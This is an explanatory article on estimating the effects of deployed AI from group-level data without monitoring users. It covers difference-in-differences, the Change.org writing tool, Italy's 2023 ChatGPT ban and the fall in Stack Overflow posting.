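# Measuring the effects of deployed AI from aggregate data, without monitoring individual users

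## Why the effects of AI are hard to see, and what a comparison of groups can offer

Aggregate data are figures for groups, such as places, occupations, platforms or weeks, with no record of what any one person did with an AI system. Examples are a state's average exam score and the number of questions that programmers post on a website in a given week. Economists and advertising researchers have spent decades learning to estimate effects from such figures, for example how a higher minimum wage affects employment or whether a television campaign sold more cars. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have applied the same methods to chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools. These methods don't require anyone to read what individual people typed. The drawback is that group figures change for many reasons besides AI.

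Chatbots may have changed how much children learn at school. Around 80% of American high school students reported using AI tools in early 2025, and a chatbot can explain a geometry proof or write out the homework. The net effect should show up in exams that students take without AI. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) examines average scores across the United States. The study has no data on which students used ChatGPT, so it uses the summer drop in each region's ChatGPT activity in 2023 and 2024 to gauge how much of that activity was schoolwork. A larger drop suggests a larger share. In regions with large drops, high school scores were almost exactly what they would otherwise have been, in every subject and for both strong and weak students.

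An interaction log, the provider's record of what users typed and what the system answered, contains no exam results. Schools and examination boards hold those results, so OpenAI cannot measure effects on exam scores from its conversations alone. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a system that identifies "learning moments" in de-identified chats, grades them, and follows the same learner over time. The system includes exam scores only where a partner supplies them. One such partnership, with the University of Tartu and Stanford, covers nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Linking the students' chats to their scores required the cooperation of a national school system.

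### When logs are missing or unwelcome

Some logs never reach a provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on a private machine. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that usage data is then hard to collect at scale because the hosts are small and scattered. A provider may also choose not to keep logs. OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing requests from business customers on its "zero data retention" terms, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes a stricter service that OpenAI began piloting in November 2026. Prompts and answers stay encrypted on isolated hardware, and OpenAI cannot read them even while its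 model is processing them.

Where logs do exist, outsiders seldom get them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from three workshops on monitoring AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Activity logs can contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing.

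A single provider's log also records only part of the AI use of anyone who uses more than one product. Employees with an approved AI tool at work sometimes ask questions through a personal account on another service, and their employer has no way of knowing. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied secondary school students in a Chinese county where the popular tools were Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen. A complete record of one student's AI use for homework might require logs from several of these companies.

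Reading chat logs also intrudes on users, who talk to chatbots about their health, marriages and employers and expect the conversation to stay private. Software can reduce the intrusion by summarising conversations in bulk, as the AI company Anthropic does with a tool named Clio. But Clio's developers caution, in words that Rao and colleagues quote, that chat data do not let anyone "directly observe the full societal effects of AI system use." Privacy is only part of the case for aggregate data, because even a researcher with every chat log would need other sources for wages, exam results and hospital admissions.

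### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a school's test scores rise by five points in the year its students start using a chatbot. The chatbot's effect is five points only if scores would otherwise have stayed the same. The counterfactual is the outcome that would have occurred if the AI system had not been deployed. No dataset contains it, because the students did use the chatbot that year. All the methods in this field estimate the counterfactual from something observable, usually another group.

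Each of them needs assumptions to get from what is observed to what is missing. Economists use "identification" for the assumptions under which a pattern in the data equals the effect they want to measure. In the American school study, the main assumption is that places where students adopted ChatGPT quickly were not also recovering unusually fast or slowly from COVID-19, since scores were still recovering when ChatGPT arrived. More data of the same kind would not make this assumption true, but researchers can look for signs that it is false. The study repeats the analysis on pupils in grades 3 to 8, the youngest of whom were unlikely to be doing schoolwork with ChatGPT, and finds estimates close to zero. If high-use regions had simply been recovering at a different pace, younger children's scores should have shown it.

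It also matters which effect one wants to know, because three different quantities go by the name of AI's "impact".

The first is how much people use AI. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask the companies hosting models for usage totals by industry and by region, which would reveal nothing about any individual. Researchers could use these totals to decide where to look for effects, but not to determine whether the effects are good, bad or nil.

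The second is what AI does to the people who use it. Using a tool is different from having access to it. The access effect is the effect of making an AI system available to a group, whether or not each member uses it; statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. OpenAI reported such effects from a trial with over 300 college students, some of whom could revise with ChatGPT's "study mode" while others had only ordinary online resources. Students used the tool to different extents in their nominal 40 minutes. Among all students with access, microeconomics scores were roughly 15% higher than in the control group, while the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance.

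When only some of the people offered AI use it, the access effect is smaller than the effect on users. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports both for the same experiment. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), and the effect on those who used AI because they had access was 0.41. Researchers usually calculate the effect on users by dividing the access effect by the difference in use between the two groups. Since 0.28 divided by 0.41 is about 0.68, access must have raised the share of students using AI by about 68 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if access has no effect on students who don't use AI. Aggregate data normally yield the access effect, which a ministry needs when deciding whether to buy a tool for every school. The effect on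 users is more relevant to a parent whose child already uses the tool.

The third quantity is the effect on society as a whole, which can differ from the sum of the effects on users. If a chatbot helps an applicant write a better cover letter and get a job that would have gone to a rival, the number of jobs stays the same. A study of users could then correctly report a benefit even though a study of employment across the whole town found no effect.

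### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to build a counterfactual from group figures is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that did not get the AI system from the change over the same period in a group that did. For example, the method could compare changes in an index of output between two regions, one of which gets an AI system at the start of a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
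|---|---|---|---|
| Region with AI | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Region without AI | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 6 |

Comparing the regions only at the end would give 112 − 86 = 26, but most of that gap existed before the AI system was introduced. Looking only at the region with AI would give 12, which includes the effect of anything that raised output in both regions. Subtracting the second region's change from the first's removes both errors and leaves 6. The method estimates that without AI, output in the first region would have risen from 100 to 106.

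The 106 depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI system. The groups can start at different levels. If the first region had already been pulling ahead by 2 points a year, it would have gained 8 without AI, so its counterfactual is 108 and the effect is 4. If the second region had been catching up by 2 points a year, the counterfactual is 104 and the effect is 8. The four numbers in the table are the same in all three cases, so a researcher cannot tell from them which case is real. Figures from earlier years would show a long-standing divergence, but they cannot rule out a new one that began in the same year as the AI system.

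The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in points or percentages. The second region grew by 6 points, which is 7.5%. If regions tend to grow by the same percentage, the first would have reached 107.5 without AI, and the effect is 4.5 points. Trends that are parallel in points are not parallel in percentages unless the two groups start at the same level or do not change at all, so the analyst has to decide which assumption is more believable.

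Strömberg and colleagues applied the method to records of 26,811 students, who reported when they first used AI. They grouped students by the month they started, measured how each group's exam scores changed from the month before, and subtracted the change among students who never started. Six months after students started using AI, their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20% relative to the comparison group, though their homework marks had risen.

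This is very far from the American result of almost no effect. If 80% of a county's students used AI and each lost 20%, the county's average would be about 16% lower than otherwise, which would be hard to miss. The American measure may explain part of the gap. The depth of the summer fall reflects the share of local ChatGPT use that is for school but is a poor guide to the amount, and a rough measure of use tends to pull an estimate towards zero. The American figures also stop in 2024. But the Chinese estimate is weak on parallel trends, because students chose when to start using AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school may turn to a chatbot for that reason, and the method would then attribute to the chatbot a decline that was already coming. The size of the estimate, 1.4 standard deviations, also calls for caution. Averaging across subjects inflates it, and according to the paper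 it would be about half as large on the more usual scale, but that is still far above the median effect of 0.10 in 747 randomised trials in education. The American data make a loss of that size across a whole country hard to believe, but they are much weaker evidence against a smaller loss, or against a large one among students who have AI do all their homework.

### Why AI is a hard case

Difference-in-differences works best when a change reaches one place but not another, as when one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not. But ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day. As *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* notes, that leaves no variation in availability, only in how much people used it, and heavy users of a new product differ from other people in other ways.

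Untreated groups have since become scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI invited software developers to reach its "collective 1.2B weekly users" through ChatGPT (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026) concluded from a national survey of 1,017 American teenagers that AI had become a routine part of their schoolwork by that spring. In the example of the two regions, suppose that half the people in the first used AI and nobody in the second did. An effect of 6 points for the region then means 12 for each user, provided that non-users neither gained nor lost. If use rises to 80% in the first region and 70% in the second, AI adds 9.6 points to the first and 8.4 to the second, but the comparison shows a difference of only 1.2. A researcher who knew both rates of use could divide 1.2 by the difference between them, 0.1, and recover the 12. But the same division would turn a one-point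 difference caused by something else, such as a bad harvest or a factory closure, into a ten-point error in the estimated effect per user.

AI also changes while it is being studied. Uptake in the Chinese county sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek released two successive models, so "having started using AI" meant something different for students who began a few months apart. Measures of use also become outdated. The summer drop in ChatGPT activity disappeared in 2025, probably because personal uses had outgrown schoolwork. Group data also provide few observations. The American study had 102 for college-entrance scores, covering fifty states and the District of Columbia over two years, which was too few to say much about those exams either way.

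Researchers have therefore looked for groups that can still be compared. Some launches and bans affected only certain countries or workplaces, which can be compared with others. After a global release, researchers may still be able to compare a website that chatbots can replace with a similar one that they can't, or with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unaffected series. Labour economists compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Where companies don't release usage figures, researchers estimate use from web searches and changes in the wording of published text. They also draw on advertising research, which uses regressions that relate total sales to past spending, and trials that run a campaign in some randomly chosen regions but not in others. Effects on an entire economy are harder to measure with any of these methods, because the comparison group is usually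 part of the same economy.

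## Launches and bans that reached some places and not others

Companies sometimes release an AI feature in one country weeks before another, and regulators sometimes block a service that neighbouring countries still allow. While the difference lasts, one group has the AI system and another does not, and neither group chose whether to have it, unlike the students in Strömberg and colleagues' study. In 2023 the petition website Change.org and an Italian regulator each created such a difference.

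### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 Change.org, a site where anyone can write or sign a petition, added a tool built on an OpenAI model that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from 2 October, but Australians didn't get it until late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, compared the two groups during the eleven weeks in between. They downloaded 1.5 million public petitions and checked the launch dates with Change.org. They knew who had access to the tool but not who used it.

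Their main comparison covers 279,131 petitions in English, from 65 weeks before the tool existed and the 11 weeks after its launch. It leaves out the 26 weeks from April to September 2023, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users in the three countries that later received it. The researchers did not know how many people took part in the tests, and Change.org was still adjusting the model's instructions. Including those months in the baseline would have added AI-written petitions to it, while including them in the post-launch period would have diluted the effect with petitions from people who had no access.

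For each country and week, the researchers took the median, which is the value in the middle when all petitions are sorted by, say, length. They then fitted the standard difference-in-differences regression for data with many periods:

outcome = country level + week level + β × access + error

The country level accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Canadians always writing longer petitions. The week level accounts for anything that changes in all four countries at once. Access equals 1 in weeks when a country had the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of access. The last column below gives the range of effects that fit the data by the usual statistical standard.

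| Measure | Level before | Access effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, in words | 110 | +53.6 | +47.1 to +60.2 |
| Median reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.49 | +1.14 to +1.83 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 points |

Petitions became harder to read and 49% longer. They also became more alike, with average similarity rising by 23%. To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model to turn each petition into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then compared every pair of petitions from the same country and week.

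Across the four countries combined, median length rose from 110 to 201 words. In the regression, the Change.org tool accounts for about 54 of the 91 added words. Much of the rest probably came from ChatGPT and similar services, which Australians could also use. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 91 words to the tool.

The longer petitions did no better. Corpus and colleagues registered their main measure of success, a comment within 30 days, before the analysis, so they could not pick whichever measure gave the most striking result, though they added the similarity analysis later. The interval for comments runs from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of about one. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures also tended to be lower with the tool, but the decline disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people and petitions on the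 site. These results are good evidence that the tool did not help much, but weak evidence that it did harm.

Graduate students rated the writing quality of a sample of 417 petitions, giving those from before the launch an average of 2.73 out of 5 and those from after it 3.43, so bad drafts do not explain this. Before the tool arrived, better-written petitions were also more likely to attract comments, so anyone who measured only the quality of the text would have predicted more successful petitions. The researchers suggest that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't write, or that readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, but they cannot tell which from their data.

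The comparison with Australia is valid only if trends there and in the other three countries would have stayed parallel without the tool. Over the 65 weeks before the launch, the researchers found no significant difference between these trends. They also ran a placebo test with an imaginary launch in October 2022 and found no effect. New Zealand and India also received the tool late, but their earlier trends did not match, so the researchers used them only in a synthetic control check, which gave similar results. They did not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because its trend had already differed between countries.

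Australia's later access to the tool provided the most convincing check. Before the tool arrived, fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share jumped to 4–5% in the three early countries around October 2023, and in Australia around December. Another cause could explain this pattern only if it arrived in each place when the tool did.

The study's evidence from people who wrote more than one petition is less persuasive. Among writers who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second. But the odds also fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by 18% among those who never had it, though the 18% drop could be due to chance. Second petitions seem to do worse regardless of access, and there is no clear evidence here that gaining access made the drop bigger.

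### From access to use

To estimate the effect on users, a researcher has to divide the extra 54 words by the difference in use between the two groups. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier to recognise AI-written petitions. In the last full week before Australia received the tool, the classifier labelled 67.9% of petitions as AI-generated in the countries with access and 27.7% in Australia.

The right divisor is the gap, about 40 percentage points, rather than 67.9%, because some of those people would have used ChatGPT anyway. This gives 53.6 ÷ 0.402 ≈ 133 words per user. The classifier also labelled 8.8% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as AI-generated. If it wrongly flags the same proportion of human-written petitions everywhere, the true gap is 0.402 ÷ (1 − 0.088) ≈ 0.44, and the estimate falls to about 122 words.

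Even this is rough, because dividing by the share of writers who use AI works for averages but not for medians. Suppose five petitions have 40, 80, 110, 150 and 400 words, and AI then adds 140 words to two of them. The average rises by 280 ÷ 5 = 56 words whichever two they are, and 56 ÷ 0.4 gives the correct 140. The change in the median depends on which two grow. If the two shortest grow, to 180 and 220 words, the median rises from 110 to 180, and dividing the increase by 0.4 gives 175. If the two longest grow, the median stays at 110 and the estimate is zero.

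The classifier behind the Change.org figures relies partly on whether a petition has more than 100 words, so the estimate of use is partly an estimate of length. The division also assumes that people who would have used ChatGPT anyway would have written petitions of the same length with either tool. The estimated effect of 120 to 130 words per user is therefore only a guide to the order of magnitude.

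### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after meeting the authority's demands. Neighbouring countries kept access during those four weeks. Few people expected the ban, and the authority imposed it because of privacy concerns, not economic conditions.

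Three studies of programmers used data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. GitHub publishes a time-stamped record of everything users do in open projects. The records identify individual accounts, so they are more detailed than the regional averages in most aggregate studies, but they include no information about anyone's use of AI.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. That figure is based on a narrow measure of output, whether a user published a release (a finished version of a program ready for others to install). The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their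 activity showed no significant change.

On an average day, only 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample had about 960 Italian users with an organisation, so the estimate amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days. The standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) is 0.5 points, so the data are consistent with a fall in the release rate of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The researchers also examined four measures in two groups of users over those two days, and only one of the eight results was significantly negative. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about a third.

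The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. They found no significant effect on overall output, although users closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Output rose among less experienced users, those with accounts created in 2017 or later. The share of them who produced anything on a given day rose by about 8%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers attribute this to beginners no longer getting faulty code from ChatGPT that they couldn't recognise as faulty.

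Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. For each user, they added up the projects started, the code changes saved and the changes proposed to other people's projects. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among novices (the quarter of users with the newest accounts) and did not change significantly among anyone else.

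| Study | Users | Period after the ban began | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | about 8,000 | 2 business days | Published a release that day | Down about 50%, only among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | 4 working days | Produced any output that day | No overall change; up about 8% among the less experienced |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 4 weeks of ban, 4 weeks after | Weekly total of contributions | Down 6.4% during the ban; down 15.2% among novices |

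The two studies measure different outcomes, which explains part of their disagreement. A developer who saves nine changes a day instead of ten has lost output by Bonabi and colleagues' measure, but has still "produced something" by Kreitmeir and Raschky's. Output could therefore fall modestly without changing the share of people at work. The difference in measures does not explain the results for beginners, who would have had to be active on more days while producing much less in total. The two groups of beginners differ somewhat, since Kreitmeir and Raschky count half their sample as less experienced and Bonabi and colleagues count only a quarter of theirs as novices, but the novices should fall almost entirely within the larger group.

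Bonabi and colleagues think the results differ because software projects take weeks, so four days may be too short to see the damage. But their own estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban, relative to the week before. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared almost the same days and found no fall, so the longer window cannot explain why the two studies' results for that week differ.

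Many Italians also got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a person's internet traffic through another country, and the Tor network hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries in both their papers. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Over the week, the number of people connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

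When people evade a ban, its measured effect is smaller than that of a complete ban. If half of the people who relied on ChatGPT kept using it, the measured loss is half of what a complete ban would have caused. But evasion cannot turn a loss into a gain, so it does not explain why beginners improved in one study and declined in another. It could also explain the drop in releases, which Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper attributes to the time people spent looking for a way around the block. If so, the drop measures the inconvenience of a sudden ban and is weak evidence of ChatGPT's value.

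To check that evasion had not distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first week of the ban. They thought few people would have set up a VPN by then, but search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests they were wrong. Their check on whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available, is more informative. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. Some switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

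Dividing the ban's effect by the share of Italian developers who lost ChatGPT gives the effect per user, which helps to judge whether these estimates are believable. That share is unknown, but suppose it was 30%, after allowing for evasion. A 6.4% fall in total output would then mean a loss of about 21% for each of them, if they had been as productive as everyone else. That agrees with a field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite, in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, since losing a 26% gain reduces output by 21%. For novices, the same calculation gives a loss of 51%. If only 15% of novices had lost ChatGPT, their output could not have fallen by 15.2% even if those 15% had stopped working entirely. The overall estimate is plausible, but the one for novices can be right only if they were using ChatGPT very widely four months after its release and depended on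 it very heavily.

Another of Bonabi and colleagues' findings suggests that something besides ChatGPT was changing. Reviews, discussions and bug reports did not fall significantly in Italy during the ban, but after it ended they rose to 9.6% above their level before the ban, relative to France and Portugal. Restoring access to ChatGPT should only have returned activity to its earlier level. The researchers propose that developers had "released capacity" and used it to help others, but developers would have had the same capacity in February, before the ban. A simpler explanation is that Italian activity on GitHub had drifted away from activity in the other two countries by May. A drift large enough to produce the 9.6% rise could also have produced the 6.4% difference.

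### Share prices and analysts

The ban also gave investors a reason to reconsider what ChatGPT was worth to Italian companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. They classed companies as highly exposed if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could help with many tasks. They measured how far the shares of exposed companies fell behind those of less exposed ones in Italy, then subtracted the same gap among the matched companies abroad. By this measure, the shares of exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the ban.

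This figure is a difference between kinds of company, so it does not mean that the ban lowered the Italian stock market by 9%. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant movement in the market as a whole. Some companies may have gained if the ban held back smaller rivals that relied on ChatGPT.

An effect of 9% is also too large to come from four weeks of lost work. A company whose shares cost 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors must have feared a longer restriction, or something else must have hurt these companies in April. The shares of exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that such companies react more to bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government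 debt in August 2022, exposed companies did no worse than others.

Their comparison of financial analysts is better controlled. Analysts in Italy and abroad often cover the same Italian company and follow the same news about it. During the ban, the probability that a company's analysts in Italy issued any forecast in a month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to its analysts elsewhere. News about the company cannot explain this difference, but the Italian calendar might, because the ban included the national holiday on 25 April and the comparison period was January to March. Comparing the same months in other years would help to separate the effect of the ban from that of the calendar. Trading costs also suggest that the ban had an effect. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a share widened for Italian companies, and it widened less for those with many foreign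 shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT.

### When only one country differs

The GitHub data cover tens of thousands of users, but the ban happened only once, in one country. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would have affected many of them together. All three GitHub studies calculate their margins of error as if each user's results varied independently of everyone else's. If Italian users tend to have good or bad weeks at the same time, the true margins are wider.

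Suppose that events shared by everyone in a country account for a proportion ρ of the variation in people's outcomes. A standard formula then implies that n people in that country provide as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 people are equivalent to about 91 independent people. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so even a million people would be equivalent to no more than 100.

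A placebo test in Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper shows shared variation of this kind. They repeated their analysis for the week before the ban and found that the acceptance of Italian users' proposed changes had fallen significantly. For less experienced users, the fall was 0.6 percentage points, on the edge of significance. After the ban, acceptance for this group rose by 1.2 points. That rise is the strongest result in the paper and the only finding on beginners' output that clearly remains significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. But the week of the unexplained fall is also the baseline for the real comparison, so up to half of the rise may have been a return to normal.

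The usual remedy is to "cluster" the standard errors, which allows for shocks shared by everyone in a group. Clustering by country would be right for a ban or launch that applies to whole countries. But the method estimates how much countries vary by comparing them, and with only three or four it tends to underestimate that variation and produce false positives. Corpus and colleagues therefore clustered the Change.org data by month, which gave them 18 groups, and widened their intervals slightly because 18 is still a small number. This accounts for events that affect every country in a given month, but not for something that happened only in Australia and lasted the whole eleven weeks.

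One such event was Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023, twelve days after the tool launched elsewhere, which could easily have changed what people petitioned about. The researchers found no shift in the share of petitions about government, and their results for length and reading level remained significant when they clustered by country. A sudden 49% increase in length is hard to attribute to local events, especially since the same change in vocabulary later appeared in Australia when the tool launched there. Local events could much more easily explain a change of two or three percentage points in comments.

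Another remedy is a permutation test. The analyst repeats the calculation as if each country in turn were the one that differed, and counts how often the result is as large as the real one. With four countries, the real result would be the largest a quarter of the time by chance, so no result can be very convincing. With the 25 EU countries in Kreitmeir and Raschky's search and Tor data, that chance is 1 in 25, or 4%, just below the conventional limit of 5%.

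Studying more episodes would help more than studying more users. Service outages are an obvious source, because they happen repeatedly and users don't choose them. A worldwide outage affects every country, but at different local times. An outage at ten in the morning in Rome comes at one in the morning in San Francisco, so Italian office workers lose the tool while most Californians are asleep. A researcher could average over dozens of outages, so that an unrelated event in one country would matter little. The result would show only what people do when a tool fails for an hour. They may take a break and catch up later, and many could switch to a competing service. Switching is also a problem when a company withdraws a single model for some weeks, because the comparison then measures how much better that model was than the next one available, rather than the effect of having AI.

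### When places start at different times

Including more places makes the standard errors more trustworthy, but launches and bans rarely start in all of them on the same day. Staggered starts can badly distort the regression that Corpus and colleagues used. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that this happens because the regression averages many comparisons between pairs of groups, and in some of them the "untreated" group has already received the treatment.

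Suppose two colleges get a chatbot a year apart. At each college, the chatbot raises an anxiety index by 2 points in its first year of use and by 6 in its second. Without the chatbot, the index would have stayed at zero.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that starts in year 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| College that starts in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From year 1 to year 2, anxiety rises by 2 at the early college and stays the same at the late one, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of 2. From year 2 to year 3, the late college gets its chatbot and anxiety there rises by 2. But anxiety at the early college rises by 4, because the harm there is still growing. With the early college as the comparison group, the estimate is 2 − 4 = −2, as if the chatbot had reduced anxiety. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so its estimate is exactly zero, even though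 the chatbot raised anxiety at both colleges in every year they had it.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*. Their estimator calculates a separate effect for each starting group g in each period t, using only groups that have not started yet, or never do, as comparisons:

ATT(g, t) = average of Y_t(g) − Y_t(0) among the members of group g

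Here Y_t(g) is the outcome in period t for a group that started in period g, and Y_t(0) is what the outcome would have been if the group had never started. The analyst then averages these separate effects, with weights chosen for the question. In the example, the method gives the correct effect of 2 for the early college in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because by then every college has the chatbot. To measure effects that build up over years, researchers need some places that go without the AI for just as long.

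This problem did not arise on Change.org. Three countries started on the same day and Australia did not start during the study period, so Corpus and colleagues could use Callaway and Sant'Anna's software to estimate one effect for each week. Bonabi and colleagues point out that a sudden ban has the same advantage, since everyone in Italy lost ChatGPT at once. The problem does arise in studies like Strömberg and colleagues', where students took up AI in different months, so comparing each month's starters with students who never started is safer than putting all the students into one regression.

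*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the best-known study to use staggered arrival to measure the harm of a digital product. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in 2006. The study combined the dates of its arrival at each college with an existing national health survey of American students, which did not record who used Facebook. After the site reached a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms such as depression, relative to colleges that did not yet have it. The newer estimators for staggered starts gave similar results.

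Facebook opened first at elite colleges, whose students differed from others, but this biases the comparison only if their mental health was also on a different trend. The researchers' preferred explanation for the result is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The result is the effect of having access to Facebook, and converting it into an effect on users would be risky because students without accounts could also suffer if their friends began organising their social lives on the site. Dividing by the share of users would then attribute the whole change to membership.

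A similar study of chatbots and mental health would need a survey that began before chatbots arrived and colleges that received them at different times, as the Facebook study had. Surveys of students' health still exist, and universities buy chatbot subscriptions at different times, but their students can already use free versions on their phones. Comparing universities by when they subscribed would therefore measure the effect of a better or more convenient chatbot on students who mostly had one already. That effect could be close to zero even if chatbots had a large effect on students' mental health.

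## Global releases: comparison platforms and synthetic controls

Because OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries on the same day, researchers who study its effects compare the outcome they are studying with something that the release should hardly have affected. This might be activity on a forum in a country where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, activity on a subject that the early model handled badly, or the frequency of a word that ChatGPT uses no more often than people do. The comparison works only if the two series moved together before the release and ChatGPT did not affect the comparison series afterwards. Anyone can check the first condition, but the second is much harder to establish.

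### Questions on Stack Overflow

Before chatbots, programmers asked many of their questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar forums from January 2022 to May 2023. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two cover university and research mathematics. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced school mathematics exams, so mathematicians had little reason to switch to it.

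The researchers used the same kind of regression as Corpus and colleagues, with the logarithm of weekly posts as the outcome. They estimated a coefficient of −0.163, which means posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 1 − e^(−0.163) = 15% relative to the other forums over the 25 weeks after the release. The estimated weekly drop grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

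The raw number of posts fell further, by a third, from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. If ChatGPT reduced posts by 25%, they would have fallen by about 11% without it, since 0.667 ÷ 0.75 = 0.889.

ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison forums too, because Russian and Chinese programmers could reach it through a VPN. The researchers therefore call 25% a lower bound. If the comparison forums lost 5% of their posts to ChatGPT, the true fall on Stack Overflow was 1 − 0.75 × 0.95, or about 29%. But anything else that reduced posting on Stack Overflow alone would make the estimate too large.

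One candidate is Stack Overflow's ban on posts written by ChatGPT, introduced within a week of the release. The ban may have discouraged some people from answering at all. The estimated fall in questions alone is 10%, on the edge of statistical significance, and this may be a better guide to how many problems people took to ChatGPT instead. The estimate of the average fall in posts is also very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 25%. Like the intervals in the Change.org study, this interval does not allow for a lasting change in one group alone, and five forums are too few for a permutation test to help much.

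Differences between programming languages are stronger evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which had supplied the most training data. Across 69 topics, posts tended to fall more for languages used in more GitHub projects (a correlation of −0.45). A site-wide rule or a general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would not obviously produce this pattern.

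In Stack Overflow's survey of 89,184 developers, by contrast, ChatGPT users were only 2.7% less likely than similar non-users to contribute every week. The survey recruited people largely through the site, so it tended to miss those who had stopped visiting, whereas the weekly totals reflect their departure.

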